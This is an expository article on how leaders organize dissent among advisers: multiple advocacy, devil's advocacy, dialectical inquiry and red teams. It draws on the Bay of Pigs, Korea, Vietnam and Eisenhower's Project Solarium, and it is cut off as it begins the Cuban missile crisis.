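# Multiple advocacy and institutionalized devil's advocacy in executive decision-making

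## Why do leaders with many advisers still hear only one side?

Multiple advocacy and institutionalized devil's advocacy are ways of organizing disagreement among a leader's advisers. In multiple advocacy, officials who disagree argue their own views before the executive (a president, a prime minister, the head of an agency) while a neutral manager keeps the debate balanced. In devil's advocacy, a person or office has the job of arguing against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. The political scientist Alexander George set out multiple advocacy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Devil's advocacy is much older and takes its name from an office of the Catholic Church. Both address the problem that a leader can have dozens of advisers, some with serious doubts about a plan, and still approve it without hearing a proper case against it.

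### The Bay of Pigs

A standard example is the American decision to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Under President Eisenhower, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had begun training the exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy inherited the project in January. About 1,400 men went ashore on April 17. Castro's remaining aircraft sank ships carrying most of their ammunition, the popular uprising that the planners expected never came, and by April 19 the exiles had lost.

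*Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), traces what happened to the doubts officials had before the 1961 invasion of Cuba. A committee under General David Gray reviewed the plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and was somewhat pessimistic. The Chiefs toned down this pessimism in their report, which gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Gray later said his committee expected readers to take those words as "not too good", but Kennedy's new civilian team took them as an endorsement.

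Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, called the Bay of Pigs plan "profoundly disturbing" in a memorandum of March 31, but he addressed it to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and it did not reach the president. Senator William Fulbright sent Kennedy a long memo arguing that the invasion was illegal and might well fail, and Kennedy invited him to repeat the argument at a meeting on April 4. When Fulbright finished, Kennedy skipped discussion and asked those at the table to vote yes or no. Nobody voted no, though several of them later claimed to have had serious doubts.

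Kennedy had asked for disagreement. According to a National Security Archive chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, he wrote twice in early February to McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, asking whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba and to see any that remained. Bundy replied that Defense and the CIA were enthusiastic and the State Department much cooler. On February 18 Rusk argued for delay in front of the president, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, an official digest of the documents. Kennedy therefore knew that his advisers disagreed, but he never got a worked-out case against the plan that its sponsors had to answer.

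Kennedy liked the Bay of Pigs plan partly because a beaten force could supposedly melt into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. That was plausible at the original landing site, near the city of Trinidad, but the beach at the Bay of Pigs was surrounded by swamps and the mountains were eighty miles away. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out. According to the State Department's digest, however, Kennedy asked about this option on March 29, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, answered that the force would have to withdraw by sea or air if it failed. If Bissell did give that answer, hearing it once was not enough to change Kennedy's mind, because on April 8 he was still telling an aide that the men could melt into the mountains.

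The dissenters also weakened their own case. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, was the best-known internal opponent of the Bay of Pigs invasion. In a February memorandum to Kennedy, he warned of protest around the world, but conceded that the "drastic decision" might prove necessary and suggested luring Castro into attacking first. In a second memorandum, on April 5, he opposed the landing, but judged that its risks only "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning it. Kennedy could reasonably have concluded from this that the question was close.

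Rusk's position is harder to establish. Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed* reports that he told Kennedy on April 4 that he supported the plan, though he "privately had no heart for it". This fits the account in the Harvard case. But General Gray's notes of the meeting record that Rusk opposed the plan. Gray wrote them on May 9, after the invasion had failed, so they do not settle the matter. If they are accurate, a senior cabinet member objected at the meeting and the discussion moved on.

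### Conformity, bargaining and deference

The psychologist Irving Janis made the Bay of Pigs case famous in *Groupthink*, which describes how members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He listed eight symptoms. The group feels invulnerable, explains away warnings, takes its own morality for granted and holds a crude picture of the enemy. Its members press doubters to conform, censor themselves and mistake silence for consent, and some become "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome information. Janis called Rusk a mindguard for withholding the objections of Bowles and two other officials. He also faulted Kennedy, who asked more skeptical questions than anyone else, for letting the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately without asking who else shared it.

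It is unclear how far groupthink explains the decision. Kennedy's team had been in office for less than three months, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, was a holdover from the previous administration, so the group may not have been cohesive. Janis also defined groupthink as members suppressing their doubts without noticing it, which he distinguished from staying silent for fear of the consequences. Schlesinger deliberately kept quiet because he expected that persisting would earn him only a "name as a nuisance".

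The wider evidence is also mixed. James Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research includes a 1979 test by Philip Tetlock, who compared leaders' public statements in the failures Janis attributed to groupthink with those from the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders in the failures spoke more simplistically about the issues and more warmly about their own side, as Janis would predict, but they were no harsher about their opponents. Public statements are also only indirect evidence of what happens in closed meetings. Aldag (2022) complains in *Groupthink* that textbooks present the theory as established fact.

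Departments can narrow a leader's choices before any group meets. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) summarizes George's account. Officials want to protect their standing and dislike uncertainty, so they negotiate with each other first and then bring the executive a position they have all committed to, which leaves fewer options. A department may also commission studies from people likely to reach the conclusion it wants. Advisers can also keep quiet out of deference. The Joint Chiefs thought it impertinent to volunteer opinions on the Cuba operation because it belonged to the CIA. They still preferred Trinidad as the landing site, but the senior civilians who received their report seem to have missed this. A leader can counter these problems by moving decisions into his own office, as President Nixon did, but then his personal biases have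 more influence.

Advisers defer based on what they think the leader wants. Kennedy was eager to be rid of Castro, and by the State Department's account he also dreaded the political embarrassment of disbanding the exiles. Dulles played on this by asking whether Kennedy would be "any less anti-Communist than Eisenhower". On April 11 the president's brother Robert told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help him. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, disliked the plan but called it "Kennedy's show". Fulbright, by contrast, believed that Kennedy must have strong doubts of his own, so he did not press the matter either.

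Renshon and Renshon describe a stronger form of the same thing in President Johnson's handling of Vietnam. On their reading, Johnson became convinced for strategic reasons and then pressed his advisers to support his position. Because the consensus came after the decision, better discussion within the group might have changed little.

### Too much disagreement

More argument among advisers does not always help, because a deeply divided group can consider as few alternatives as a conformist one. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* (2016), Mintz and Wayne use "polythink" for a group so divided over the problem and its solution that it cannot form a coherent policy. They place it at the opposite end of a scale from groupthink, with good decision-making somewhere toward the middle. Members of such a group fight over turf, leak against each other and describe the same facts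 in conflicting ways. To contain the conflict, the leader may rule out options early and then refuse to reconsider them.

The outcome is often a compromise that nobody would have chosen, or no decision at all. Mintz and Wayne's example of compromise is President Obama's timetable for leaving Iraq. He had promised sixteen months, some commanders wanted twenty-three, and he settled on nineteen. That number came from balancing factions, which does not prove it was wrong. Their example of paralysis is American policy toward Iran in 2009, when containment continued largely because officials could not agree on anything else.

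The Bay of Pigs plan also involved such a compromise. The CIA and the Chiefs wanted one massive air strike to coincide with the landing. Rusk wanted no strike until the exiles held an airstrip that the planes could appear to have come from. They settled on a smaller strike two days before the landing and a second one during it. The early strike alerted Castro and definitely disabled only five of his twenty-nine planes, and the cover story that a Cuban defector had carried it out was discredited within hours. Kennedy's advisers were too compliant about whether to invade, and in the same two weeks they were too divided about how to do it. More dissent would have helped with the first problem but could easily have worsened the second, unless somebody had the authority to end the argument.

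### Four remedies

The main ways to organize dissent differ in who argues, whether those people believe what they argue, and who judges. Dissent is authentic if the person arguing holds the dissenting view and contrived if it comes from an assigned role.

| Remedy | Who argues | Do they believe it? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One person or office with orders to attack the prevailing view | Not necessarily | The executive, or the group whose plan is under attack |
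| Dialectical inquiry | One side for the plan, another for a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions | Not necessarily | The executive, who may choose either plan or form a new one |
| Red team | A group outside the planning staff, often reasoning as the adversary would | They play the adversary, but should believe in the weaknesses they report | Whoever commissioned the exercise |
| Multiple advocacy | Officials who hold different views, and outsiders where necessary | Yes | The executive; the manager of the debate takes no side |

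In March 1961, Kennedy could have made a White House aide the devil's advocate, with orders to attack the CIA's plan at every meeting. The aide could have done this without personally opposing the invasion, and would have run less risk of looking disloyal than Schlesinger did, because criticism was the assignment. A competent aide would probably have looked at a map and asked about the swamps. But the aide would not have had to propose an alternative, and everyone present would have known that the objections were assigned. Experiments can test whether listeners discount such a critic.

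The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic procedure for declaring saints. A church lawyer, officially the promoter of the faith but popularly called the *advocatus diaboli*, had to raise every reasonable objection to a candidate's virtues and miracles, whatever he privately thought. The pope made the final decision. In 1983 Pope John Paul II replaced this adversarial procedure with one closer to a historical inquiry. The post still exists, but its holder now mainly presides over the theologians who assess the case.

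Dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason developed in a 1968 dissertation on "counterplanning" that George cites, would have required a rival plan as well as objections. The CIA's plan assumed that many Cubans would rise (Bissell spoke of active support from a quarter of the population), that the United States could hide its role, and that time favored Castro. A second team would have assumed the opposite and built the best policy it could on those assumptions. Schlesinger's April memorandum outlined a possible alternative, which was to keep infiltrating small groups quietly and rely on Castro's growing unpopularity and isolation. He admitted that he could not tell whether time was on Castro's side. With a staff and a few weeks, someone could have turned his few paragraphs into a plan detailed enough to compare with the CIA's.

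A red team would have taken Castro's side and tried to defeat the Bay of Pigs landing. The planners had dismissed his T-33 jet trainers as irrelevant, but they proved devastating, and his tanks reached the beach well before anyone had thought possible. Three officers whom the Joint Chiefs sent to inspect the exiles' camp came close to doing a red team's work. They put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15 and reported that without surprise, a single plane with machine guns could sink most of the ships. Their warning was less useful to the president because they reported to the Chiefs, who gave him a milder version.

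Multiple advocacy would not have required role-playing, because the plan already had opponents. Rusk or Bowles could have argued the State Department's case, and Fulbright his own. The CIA's analysts had repeatedly reported after the revolution that Castro had massive popular support, which bore directly on whether anyone would rise against him. But the opponents lacked standing, preparation and a right of reply. Fulbright believed what he said in his speech, and by Schlesinger's account it left nearly everyone unmoved. George's system relies on a custodian, an official who manages the debate and promotes no policy of his own. The custodian would have had to correct the imbalance before the meeting, and Bundy might have done this. A yes-or-no poll after one speech meets hardly any of George's demanding conditions for the system.

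### A good process and a good outcome

None of these devices can guarantee success, so it is a mistake to judge them by outcomes alone. Mintz and Wayne cite the Vietnam decisions of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, as the classic case. Many credit the Pentagon with careful, systematic work on those decisions, which still ended in disaster. Conversely, Renshon and Renshon quote George's later view that a thorough canvass of information and options "is not always necessary to arrive at a sound decision". A leader may already have discarded some options for good reasons, or may simply be right.

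Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs landing while counting on an escape route that did not exist, which would have been a mistake even if the exiles had won. The outcome depended partly on his very late decision, on the evening of April 16, to follow Rusk's advice and cancel the second air strike. "There goes your operation," Gray said when he heard. Defenders of the plan can argue that it failed because of the cancellation, and it is hard to be sure that they are wrong, though success looks unlikely even with the strike, because there was no uprising.

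For the same reason, a single government fiasco without a devil's advocate, or a single success with one, is weak evidence that devil's advocates help. Researchers can usually find out whether a leader heard the main objections and compared real alternatives. To show that this led to better decisions, they need either many comparable cases or a problem whose right answer they already know.

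## How does Alexander George's multiple advocacy work?

When George published *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, officials in Washington were already looking for something like it. In December 1970, a State Department task force had called the department's lack of a system for adversarial challenges to its policies a major weakness. George's proposal was for the White House. He assumed that departments disagree and push their own interests, and he wanted the president to use their disagreements to analyze policy instead of suppressing them.

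Under George's system, the executive must ensure that each interesting option has an advocate, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and find and correct faults in the process before they affect his choice. A president has little time for such work, so George wanted to make the Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now usually called the national security adviser, responsible for it. He called this official the "custodian-manager".

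### Between central control and free bargaining

George called multiple advocacy a "mixed system" because it borrows from two ways of running a government that most writers treated as opposites.

Under centralized management, the president's own staff defines the questions, orders the studies and compares the options, which leaves the departments less room to fight. President Nixon ran such a system when George was writing, with Henry Kissinger as Special Assistant. Its main instrument was the study memorandum, a White House order that made the departments examine a question and set out the choices. George notes a case in which this worked well. Within the government, only the Army really wanted to keep biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialized in them. But neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the bureaucratic trouble of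 recommending a change, so the question did not reach Nixon until a study ordered from above helped bring it to him. He then renounced the weapons. But a staff strong enough to override the departments can also shut out what they know.

The other is free bargaining. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that good policy can emerge from "partisan mutual adjustment", in which many parties pursue their own aims and adapt to each other's moves without central direction. Lindblom told George that the parties need not negotiate, or even know of each other's existence. Such a system can take account of many interests that no central planner would think of. But Henry Rowen, a critic whom George cites, pointed out that an agency's bargaining power does not necessarily match its information, so a strong department can win with a poor case. Lindblom himself had conceded that bargaining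 "in the wrong place at the wrong time" explains some of the worst aspects of American government.

In George's system, officials still argue for what their departments want and bargain with one another. A custodian manages the debate and makes sure that somebody argues for any position that lacks an advocate, and an analytic staff that reports directly to the executive checks the officials' claims. George thought that this staff could also improve the bargaining by showing each advocate what he would give up in a proposed compromise before he accepted it.

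The president acts as a magistrate. He listens to the advocates, questions them and then decides, and he may choose a course that none of them proposed. Because no vote binds him, multiple advocacy differs from a committee that has to reach agreement, and the argument ends when he decides.

### What the debate needs

The model works only under certain conditions. *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos* (Wilt, 2021), a student paper, summarizes them as no maldistribution among the actors, participation by the president, and adequate time for debate and give-and-take.

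Maldistribution here means a gross inequality in power, information, analytic help or skill at argument. In George's account, an adviser may have power because he has easy access to the president and the president's trust, because he is responsible for carrying out the policy, which gives his opinion extra weight, or because he has allies in Congress and the press. Putting a representative of each department on a committee therefore achieves little if some of them lack the standing or competence to be heard. George applied this point to temporary task forces as well as to the president's regular advisers.

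Even an orderly debate can be unequal. Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, praised Truman for running meetings of the National Security Council (NSC) like a court of law. George observes that this arrangement suited Acheson because Truman relied on his judgment in foreign affairs. Acheson was much less happy with the informal group that advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, where he had less influence. He may have judged the two procedures more by his own standing in them than by their quality.

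The president has to participate because nobody else can make a cabinet secretary take an objection seriously. But his participation can bias the advice he gets, and George's model does not remove that problem. Kennedy's advisers on the Bay of Pigs watched him for signs of what he wanted, and several adjusted what they said. A president's questions often reveal a preference, but if he stays away, the strongest department runs the debate. George's magistrate therefore has to attend and ask hard questions of every side, including the one he favors, which takes self-control that a formal advisory structure cannot provide.

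A crisis most obviously threatens the time that multiple advocacy requires. In simulations by James Robinson, Charles Hermann and Margaret Hermann, which George cites, participants under crisis conditions searched less for alternatives and considered fewer of them. Earlier experiments had found that moderate stress produces more search than either no stress or intense stress. George concluded that crises make multiple advocacy harder but also more important. He thought leaders who know of the danger can protect themselves with improvised procedures, as Kennedy's group did during the Cuban missile crisis.

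### The custodian's job

Most of the custodian's work is correcting weaknesses in the debate among advisers. If an adviser with a serious argument has no staff, the custodian finds him analysts, gets him the documents and arranges time with the president. If no adviser supports a reasonable option, the custodian looks elsewhere in the government or outside it for someone who actually supports it, rather than a devil's advocate. But he must first recognize that an option is missing, which is hard when everyone he talks to has defined the problem in the same way.

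He also opens new channels of information when the president depends on one source, for the same reason that engineers use backup systems. If an embassy misses an important fact one time in five, and a second, independent source misses it equally often, both will miss it only one time in twenty-five. This gain disappears if the second source gets its information from the first. George cites the political scientist Martin Landau, who used mathematical work on redundancy to argue that overlap between government agencies is not necessarily wasteful.

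The custodian also arranges independent tests of a plan's premises. People who have spent months on an operation know more about it than anyone else, so others tend to leave the checking to them. Experts may also have a tacit agreement not to challenge each other outside their own fields. George discusses a role for a "generalist" who asks questions that specialists would not think to ask. The generalist may be an expert in something else, as long as he is willing to break the tacit agreement. George doubts the chief executive could play this role adequately himself.

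Finally, the custodian watches the whole process for malfunctions. He can do all this only if people who disagree with each other trust him, so George says he should not also be a policy adviser to the president, a public spokesman for existing policies, a guardian of the president's personal power, or an enforcer of decisions already made.

A custodian's other roles can conflict with his duty to manage the debate fairly. If he favors one option, his rivals will suspect him of using his control of the agenda to promote it. If he has just defended a policy on television, he will find it awkward to invite an attack on it. An official who guards the president's political standing has a reason to keep embarrassing choices from the president, and one who is carrying out a policy has a reason to report that it is going well. These conflicts can arise even when a custodian sincerely believes that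 he has treated an opponent's case fairly.

McGeorge Bundy, Special Assistant to Kennedy and then to Lyndon Johnson, illustrates the difficulty. George cites one writer who thought Bundy understood the tension in his position and tried to put the president's freedom of choice first. He also cites a much more hostile account by the journalist David Halberstam, in which Bundy tended to shift from arbiter to advocate. Robert Cutler, who held the post under Eisenhower, came closer to what George wanted. According to a former member of the NSC staff, all but the last of Eisenhower's Special Assistants lacked expertise in foreign affairs or defense. They ran the system for the president and were generally not independent sources of power or advice.

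### The nine malfunctions

George defined a malfunction as a failure of the process to do something that a fully rational decision-maker would do, such as gather the relevant information or compare the alternatives. He left out psychological disorders and technical accidents. Unlike Janis in his work on groupthink, he did not try to explain why each malfunction occurs. He worked from past American decisions about whether to make a commitment, intervene or escalate. The table paraphrases his nine malfunctions and lists the main case or cases he discusses for each.

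| Malfunction | Historical case |
|---|---|
| The president and his advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond | Dominican Republic, 1965 |
| Advisers debate in front of the president, but the debate leaves out important interpretations or options | Vietnam, 1964–65 |
| An unpopular option has no advocate | Korea, June 1950 |
| Advisers settle their disagreements without the president's knowledge and bring him a unanimous recommendation | The multilateral nuclear force, 1964 |
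| Advisers agree privately that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him | Korea, November 1950 |
| The president depends on a single channel of information | Bay of Pigs, 1961; Dominican Republic, 1965 |
| Only the supporters of a plan have examined its main assumptions | Bay of Pigs, 1961 |
| An adviser objects to the course the president prefers, and the president does not ask qualified people to examine the objection | Vietnam, 1961 |
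| A consensus impresses the president, who does not find out how firm it is, how his advisers reached it or whether it is justified | Bay of Pigs, 1961 |

Several of these can occur together. When a revolt broke out in the Dominican Republic in April 1965, Johnson and his advisers quickly saw it as a possible second Cuba and sent in troops. Washington did not deliberately seek a separate source of information until April 29, when it sent John Bartlow Martin, a former ambassador. By then Johnson had already decided to intervene openly and the operation was under way. The quick agreement and the single channel of information reinforced each other, because nobody had a reason to look for a second account of events that everyone thought they understood.

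In June 1950, American officials saw the North Korean attack as aggression that the United States had to resist. Describing it that way left only one acceptable response, and no one made a case for staying out. Even George Kennan, a senior diplomat who had some hesitation about using ground troops, believed that the United States had to repel the attack with all necessary force. This does not show that Truman was wrong to fight. But an advocate for staying out, even if he lost the argument completely, would have made the others explain what they were committing themselves to and where they would stop.

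The multilateral force was a plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several countries. Its supporters in the American government confronted Johnson with it in late 1964, and Bundy intervened before the president had committed himself. The journalist Philip Geyelin described Bundy as protecting the president's options. Other accounts, which George also cites, describe him as a concealed opponent of the force who had been waiting for the right time to act. Either way, Johnson heard the arguments against the plan and declined to press it. The episode is therefore good evidence that someone in Bundy's position can correct a malfunction, but it does little to show that he must be neutral to do so.

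It can also be unclear who caused a malfunction. James Thomson, a former official, wrote that Johnson's advisers on Vietnam converged on bombing the North even though he had asked for all the options. If so, the advisers failed the president, and a custodian could have sent them back to develop the other options. But other sources suggest that Johnson had told them more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. In that case, the advisers had understood him correctly. A custodian would then have had to tell Johnson that his own statements were narrowing the debate, which would have worked only if Johnson was willing to hear it.

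The table draws on only seven decisions, by three presidents, and the Bay of Pigs supplies three of the nine entries. George admitted that his evidence came from a special class of foreign policy decisions and said a broader base would be desirable. He also did not count how often the same faults occurred before decisions that turned out well. Advisers probably settle their differences in advance on hundreds of routine matters every year, harmlessly. The list is therefore more useful as a set of warning signs than as proven causes.

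### Korea in November 1950

One of these cases illustrates nearly every part of the model. In the autumn of 1950, General Douglas MacArthur, commander of the United Nations forces in Korea, was advancing through the North toward the Chinese border. Chinese troops attacked his forces at the end of October, fought for about two weeks and then disappeared. In Washington, Truman's senior advisers became very worried that MacArthur's scattered army was inviting a much larger Chinese attack, and they considered whether Truman should change MacArthur's orders. In the account made famous by the political scientist Richard Neustadt, none of them took the question to Truman, because each thought somebody else should. MacArthur launched a new offensive on November 24. The Chinese struck back almost at once with a huge force and drove his army out of North Korea.

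MacArthur was arguing for an advance, and the alternative was to stop on a line his troops could defend. Many officials privately found that attractive, but nobody was presenting it to the president as a plan. A custodian would first have asked one of these officials, perhaps an Army general, to argue for it.

That advocate would have been at a serious disadvantage. MacArthur had enormous prestige after his September landing at Inchon, which had succeeded despite his superiors' doubts. He was also on the scene, and Washington got much of its information about the battlefield from his headquarters. The custodian could have given the advocate planners to draw the defensive line and estimate what holding it would require. The custodian could also have asked for a separate assessment of Chinese strength, so that the president did not depend on a commander who wanted to advance. Above all, the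 assessment needed to test the premise that the Chinese had gone quiet because they did not intend to fight a major war.

There was probably time for this, because the anxiety in Washington peaked around November 9, fifteen days before the offensive. The custodian would then have told Truman that his advisers had a worry they were not bringing to him. Truman would have heard the advocates argue both cases in front of him and then decided. No official had the custodian's job in 1950, since Eisenhower did not create the post of Special Assistant for National Security Affairs until 1953.

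George reports that David McLellan questioned Neustadt's interpretation in a 1968 article, which first disclosed what officials had said at two meetings on November 21. Acheson and General Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff at the time of the meetings, qualified Neustadt's account in books published in 1969. At the meetings, Acheson was fairly optimistic. He told his own staff that MacArthur should have his chance to push forward before anyone changed his orders. George thinks the fear had faded because day after day had passed without much contact with Chinese forces. Administration witnesses hid this change of mood from Congress in 1951 because it would have damaged their claim to have been deeply concerned all along.

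The fault a custodian could have corrected depended on when he acted. In the second week of November, worried men were not speaking to the president. By November 21 they were in fairly sincere agreement, but it rested on a misreading of the Chinese silence. Carrying messages would no longer have helped, and only the independent test of that premise might have. MacArthur might also have won a fair debate, because the front was quiet, he had been right about Inchon, and his opponents could offer little except a fear that seemed out of date.

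### The evidence from small groups

George supplemented his historical cases with experiments on how small groups solve problems. The closest to his argument was Joseph Bower's 1965 study of 58 simulated committees, each made up of three Harvard business students, that decided how to invest a company's money. In some committees, which Bower called "rational teams", all three members had the same utility function, meaning that they valued the possible results in the same way. In the others, called "foundations", the members valued the results differently, which gave them a reason to disagree.

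In George's account of the experiment, conflict within a committee was useful for solving the problem, but severe conflict made the members less likely to agree on anything. A committee without conflict may therefore decide after too little thought, while a lot of conflict may keep even a careful committee from deciding at all.

George suggested that a president who hears the argument and then decides alone might keep the benefits of conflict while reducing the risk of deadlock. The idea is reasonable, and the whole model depends on it, but Bower could not test it with his groups. They decided by unanimity or majority vote, and apparently had no leaders with the authority to decide.

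Bower's students disagreed about what they wanted, whereas the most damaging mistakes at the Bay of Pigs were about facts, such as whether Cubans would revolt and whether the exiles could reach the mountains. People who want different things may search harder for information, or they may just hold out for their own side. The students also had no careers to protect. If Bower assigned their preferences, as experimenters usually do in such simulations, their disagreement was closer to role-playing than to the authentic dissent George wanted.

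George also relied on the psychologist Norman Maier, who had long studied how a leader can improve a group's solutions. Maier advised leaders to discuss the problem before choosing among the obvious answers, to keep early criticism from cutting off the search for new ones, and to protect minority opinions. He also advised them to ask the group for a second solution after it has found its first, because this brings out points members had overlooked or suppressed.

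Two of George's students, Mike Garner and Craig Cotora, used Maier's principles to compare how Kennedy handled the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis. They found that he violated most of the principles in the first case and followed them in the second. The comparison is suggestive because the president and many of his advisers were the same. But Garner and Cotora knew which decision had ended badly, and they were writing seminar papers about two famous cases.

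George acknowledged that the experiments were too simplified for their findings to transfer directly to governments. He claimed only that some of the findings fit what observers had noticed about real political groups. Even in industrial management, which researchers had studied far more, experts still disagreed about which systems were effective.

### Destler's objections

I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution criticized George's proposal in *Comment* (Destler, 1972), which was published directly after George's paper. He objected that George had described the custodian's role carefully but had paid very little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to perform it. He thought earlier proposals for a "First Secretary of the Government" had the same flaw. He was not reassured by the example of Cutler, whose influence seems to have been far less than George's custodian would need.

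George's own account of power makes this objection harder to answer. Officials gain influence by advising the president and by carrying out his decisions, and George forbids the custodian to do either. The custodian's only remaining source of influence is the president's confidence. But a president who trusts an aide and sees him every day will ask what he thinks. The custodian becomes an adviser if he answers, and if he keeps refusing, the president may come to rely on somebody else. Destler admitted that analysts had no good way of measuring leverage and had done little more than list its sources, but he did not think this justified ignoring the problem.

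Destler also thought that George had neglected implementation. Even when a president makes a sensible choice after an excellent debate, the government may not carry it out. Destler quoted Kissinger, who called the belief that officials consistently follow a presidential order "nonsense" and said that he had to spend considerable time making sure they did. If the custodian is not allowed to do this work, another official with the president's backing has to, and that official will soon be a rival. Destler preferred to give the central role to a team under the secretary of state, made up mainly of the department's senior policy officials. He argued that they could be responsive to the president and also influence daily operations. This arrangement would sacrifice the neutrality that George wanted, because the State Department is a party to most of the arguments.

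Finally, Destler quoted Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, who had written that a president choosing between conflicting advice "is also choosing between conflicting advisers". A decision recognizes some advisers and rebuffs others. According to Sorensen, a president will therefore pay more attention to the person who has to carry out the policy, and will hesitate to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on it. A custodian can lend a weak advocate analysts and information, but he cannot change the consequences for the president of disappointing a strong one. Open argument may even make those consequences worse, since everyone in the room sees who lost. When advisers settle disagreements in private, which George counted as a malfunction, they spare the president this embarrassment, and that may be one reason presidents tolerate the practice.

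The journal published a rejoinder by George in the same issue, but his original paper already contains the main defense on the custodian's leverage. He made the president's participation a condition of the system, so the custodian acts with the president's authority. If the president is known to want independent reviews, a cabinet secretary who ignores a request for one is ignoring the president. This answer is fair but limited, because it means the design works only for presidents who value open argument, and they are the least likely to need it.

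George later gave more attention to both problems. In his book *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy* (1980), he accepted that a president's habits of thought and tolerance for conflict limit the kind of advisory system he can use. The book also sets out five tasks that any good process should accomplish:

- get enough information and analyze it well enough to diagnose the problem;
- consider all the major values and interests that the decision affects;
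- search for a fairly wide range of options and evaluate their consequences;
- consider the problems that may arise in carrying out each option;
- stay alert to signs that the existing policy is failing, and learn from them.

The last two partly address Destler's concern about implementation. Under them, the president and his advisers are supposed to think about execution before they choose and notice afterward when something has gone wrong, but it remains unsettled who makes the departments obey.

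Moens questioned whether the custodian needs to be so strictly neutral. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (1988), he tested the model on four issues from President Carter's first two years. He concluded that it does not produce several options when the advisers already think alike, and that the custodian can then improve the process by joining the debate, though the president should keep the custodian's advice from becoming the rule. He also thought the custodian's public speaking and diplomacy need not be prohibited too strictly. In his view, the system broke down when the custodian stopped letting information and argument flow freely. This rule is looser than George's and perhaps more realistic, but it is harder to enforce, because a custodian who may argue occasionally has to judge for himself when to stop.

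Thirty years after the original paper, George and the political scientist Eric Stern reviewed the research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied the model unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate.

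## What happened when governments organized advice this way?

No government has adopted George's system exactly as he designed it. The evidence comes from American administrations that met some of his conditions but not others. Several of these administrations were in office years before he wrote the conditions down.

### Eisenhower

Eisenhower inherited a weak National Security Council in January 1953. The political scientist John Burke recounts in *The National Security Advisor and Staff* that under Truman, the State and Defense Departments wrote the first drafts of policy papers. The council's small staff had little authority, and departments increasingly sent their recommendations straight to the council, where they clashed. By late March, Robert Cutler had given Eisenhower a plan for a more orderly process, which he then ran as the first Special Assistant.

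That summer Eisenhower held Project Solarium, a secret exercise to compare Cold War strategies. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had conceived it in the White House solarium (Hudson, *Solarium at 70*, 2023). Eisenhower created three task forces, and each had to make the best possible case for one course of action (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, *Advise the President*, 2025). Task Force A, led by the diplomat George Kennan, argued for containing Soviet power (National Park Service). Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack, proposed drawing a line around the world and threatening a major American military response if the Soviet Union crossed it (Hudson, 2023). Task Force C, under Vice Admiral Richard Connolly, proposed rolling back communist gains, partly by military and covert action (Hudson, 2023). All three briefed the president on July 16.

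Solarium met most of George's conditions. Each team had its own staff. Eisenhower wrote to ask for personnel "of highest quality" and told the department concerned to pay their expenses. He took part by setting out the options and recommending members, and the teams had weeks to work without a crisis. The management was less neutral than George would have liked, because Cutler shared it with the acting secretary of state and the director of the CIA, who both led organizations with a stake in the result.

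The dissent was also partly contrived. Kennan had invented containment and did not need to pretend to support it, but the task forces argued for strategies they had been assigned. Solarium was therefore closer to three-sided dialectical inquiry than to multiple advocacy.

The strategy that Eisenhower approved in October kept containment, relied heavily on nuclear weapons to hold down its cost, and dropped the more aggressive forms of rollback. Many scholars think Solarium strongly influenced this strategy. *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) presents the exercise as a tool for governments today. But Eisenhower may have leaned toward containment from the start. In that case, the exercise may have done more to win over the supporters of rollback than to inform the president.

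In the spring of 1954, Eisenhower faced a more urgent decision. Vietnamese communist forces had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and France wanted American help. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favored an air strike. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, warned that bombing would not be enough and that the United States would end up in another large ground war in Asia, less than a year after the armistice in Korea. Congressional leaders insisted that allies take part, and Britain refused. Eisenhower did not intervene, and the garrison fell on May 7.

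This debate was closer to George's model than Solarium was because the advocates believed what they argued. Ridgway held high rank and had the support of the Army's planners, Eisenhower listened to both sides, and the argument lasted for weeks. But the president had already told the council in January that he could not imagine putting American ground troops into Southeast Asia, so Ridgway was defending a position close to the president's.

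A debate can also be vigorous but poorly informed, which is a failure under George's system. Washington depended heavily on French reports about a battle in which France wanted American help. Few officials questioned the belief that the loss of Indochina would bring down its neighbors. Eisenhower kept the United States out of the battle, but his administration then committed to supporting South Vietnam, largely because of that belief.

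### The Cuban missile crisis

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He secretly gathered a group of advisers, later named the ExComm, who argued for most of a week, mainly about whether to bomb the sites or blockade the island. On October 20 he chose the blockade. Gregory Treverton writes in *How the National Security Council typically functions* that every department with a stake in the decision had someone in the group, and that Kennedy also consulted outside experts on the Soviet Union.

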